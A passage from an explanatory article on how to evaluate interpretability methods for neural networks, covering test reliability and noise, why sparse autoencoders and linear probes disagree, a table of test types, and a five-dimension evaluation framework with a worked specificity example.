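observed correlation ≈ real correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

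where a test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences. Suppose the real correlation is 0.9. If both reliabilities are 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.45. Similar autoencoders differ less, so noise makes up more of the variation, and with reliabilities of 0.1 the observed correlation falls to 0.09. These reliabilities are invented, but Chanin did find that, on several measures, retraining the same four designs from different random starts produced a different winner each time.

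Noise is a weaker explanation for autoencoders' losses to linear probes, because the most reliable measure in Chanin's audit was based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, where autoencoders gave no consistent advantage.

The tests may also measure different things, in which case a tool that does well on one need not do well on the others. Smith and colleagues point out that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model. If so, even a perfect autoencoder would detect it poorly, while a linear probe could succeed by drawing on many concepts at once. In *SAEBench*, the best number of active features also varied with the task. Using fewer often made features easier to interpret, while using more improved reconstruction and editing.

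The tests in the table also use different reference answers, and a tool that provides no understanding can score well on each test for a different reason.

| Test | What it measures | Reference answer | How to pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Performance kept when a substitute replaces part of the model | The original model's loss | Use a huge lookup table or unreadable features |
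| Coverage | Share of parts or prompts with an acceptable explanation | A judge's verdict, or real activations on new text | Label simple patterns that even a random network would show |
| Intervention | Whether changes inside the model have the predicted effects | The model's output after the change | Find one of several circuits that pass, or let a complex map do the computation |
| Prediction | Accuracy about behaviour not yet observed | What the model goes on to do | Copy the model, or extrapolate from similar ones |
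| Planted flaw | Share of hidden flaws that investigators identify | The flaw that the organisers trained in | Search the training data, or get the model to confess |
| Practical task | Success at detection or steering, compared with simple methods | Labelled examples or a judge's ratings | Train a linear probe, or write a better prompt |

Researchers can partly separate these explanations by repeating the tests. Disagreements caused by noise should change from run to run, while tests that measure different abilities should keep disagreeing in the same way. By this standard, noise accounts for much of the disagreement about similar autoencoders. The gap between autoencoders and linear probes has persisted across many datasets and two families of models, so it more likely reflects a weakness in the tools or a difference between detecting a concept and explaining it.

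### Five dimensions instead of one score

In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues propose that researchers evaluate interpretability claims along five dimensions and report all of them:

- Attribution faithfulness: do the importance scores that a method gives to parts of the model match the measured effects of changing those parts?
- Completeness: how much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? Loss recovered belongs here.
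- Stability: do the findings survive a new random seed, slightly different settings or a paraphrased prompt?
- Causal validity: are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour?
- Human interpretability: do people predict or repair the model better with the explanation than without it?

Every dimension comes with example formulas. For specificity, which is part of causal validity, the formula is

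specificity = effect on the target behaviour / sum of the effects on the target and control behaviours

Suppose that ablating a circuit lowers the score on recalling state capitals by 0.8 and the scores on nine unrelated tasks by 0.8 each. The circuit's specificity is then 0.1, which suggests that it does something general, such as reading English. If each unrelated score fell by only 0.02, the specificity would be about 0.82.

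The survey also recommends that researchers define the behaviour and the criteria for success, choose baselines such as individual neurons, random directions and supervised probes, repeat the analysis with different seeds and settings, and report failures along with successes. The studies by Heap, Korznikov and their colleagues give good reason to add random networks and partly random autoencoders to those baselines.

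A retrained autoencoder may get equally good reconstruction and label scores with largely different features, a problem that testing for stability would expose. Requiring tests of explanations on people would also fill a gap, since most of the studies above used language models or labelled data as judges. The framework's closest measure to an auditing game is "debugging utility", which is how much an explanation increases people's chance of fixing an error.

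Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas might suit some cases better, that thresholds for success may be arbitrary, and that a full evaluation could require too many resources for large studies. Results may also depend on the task. For example, a method might work well for recalling facts but badly for reasoning.

Under the paper's framework, a strong method should do well on all five dimensions, but this may be too much to expect. The paper itself reports that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. The framework has no rule for choosing between a method that is complete but unstable and one that is stable but incomplete.
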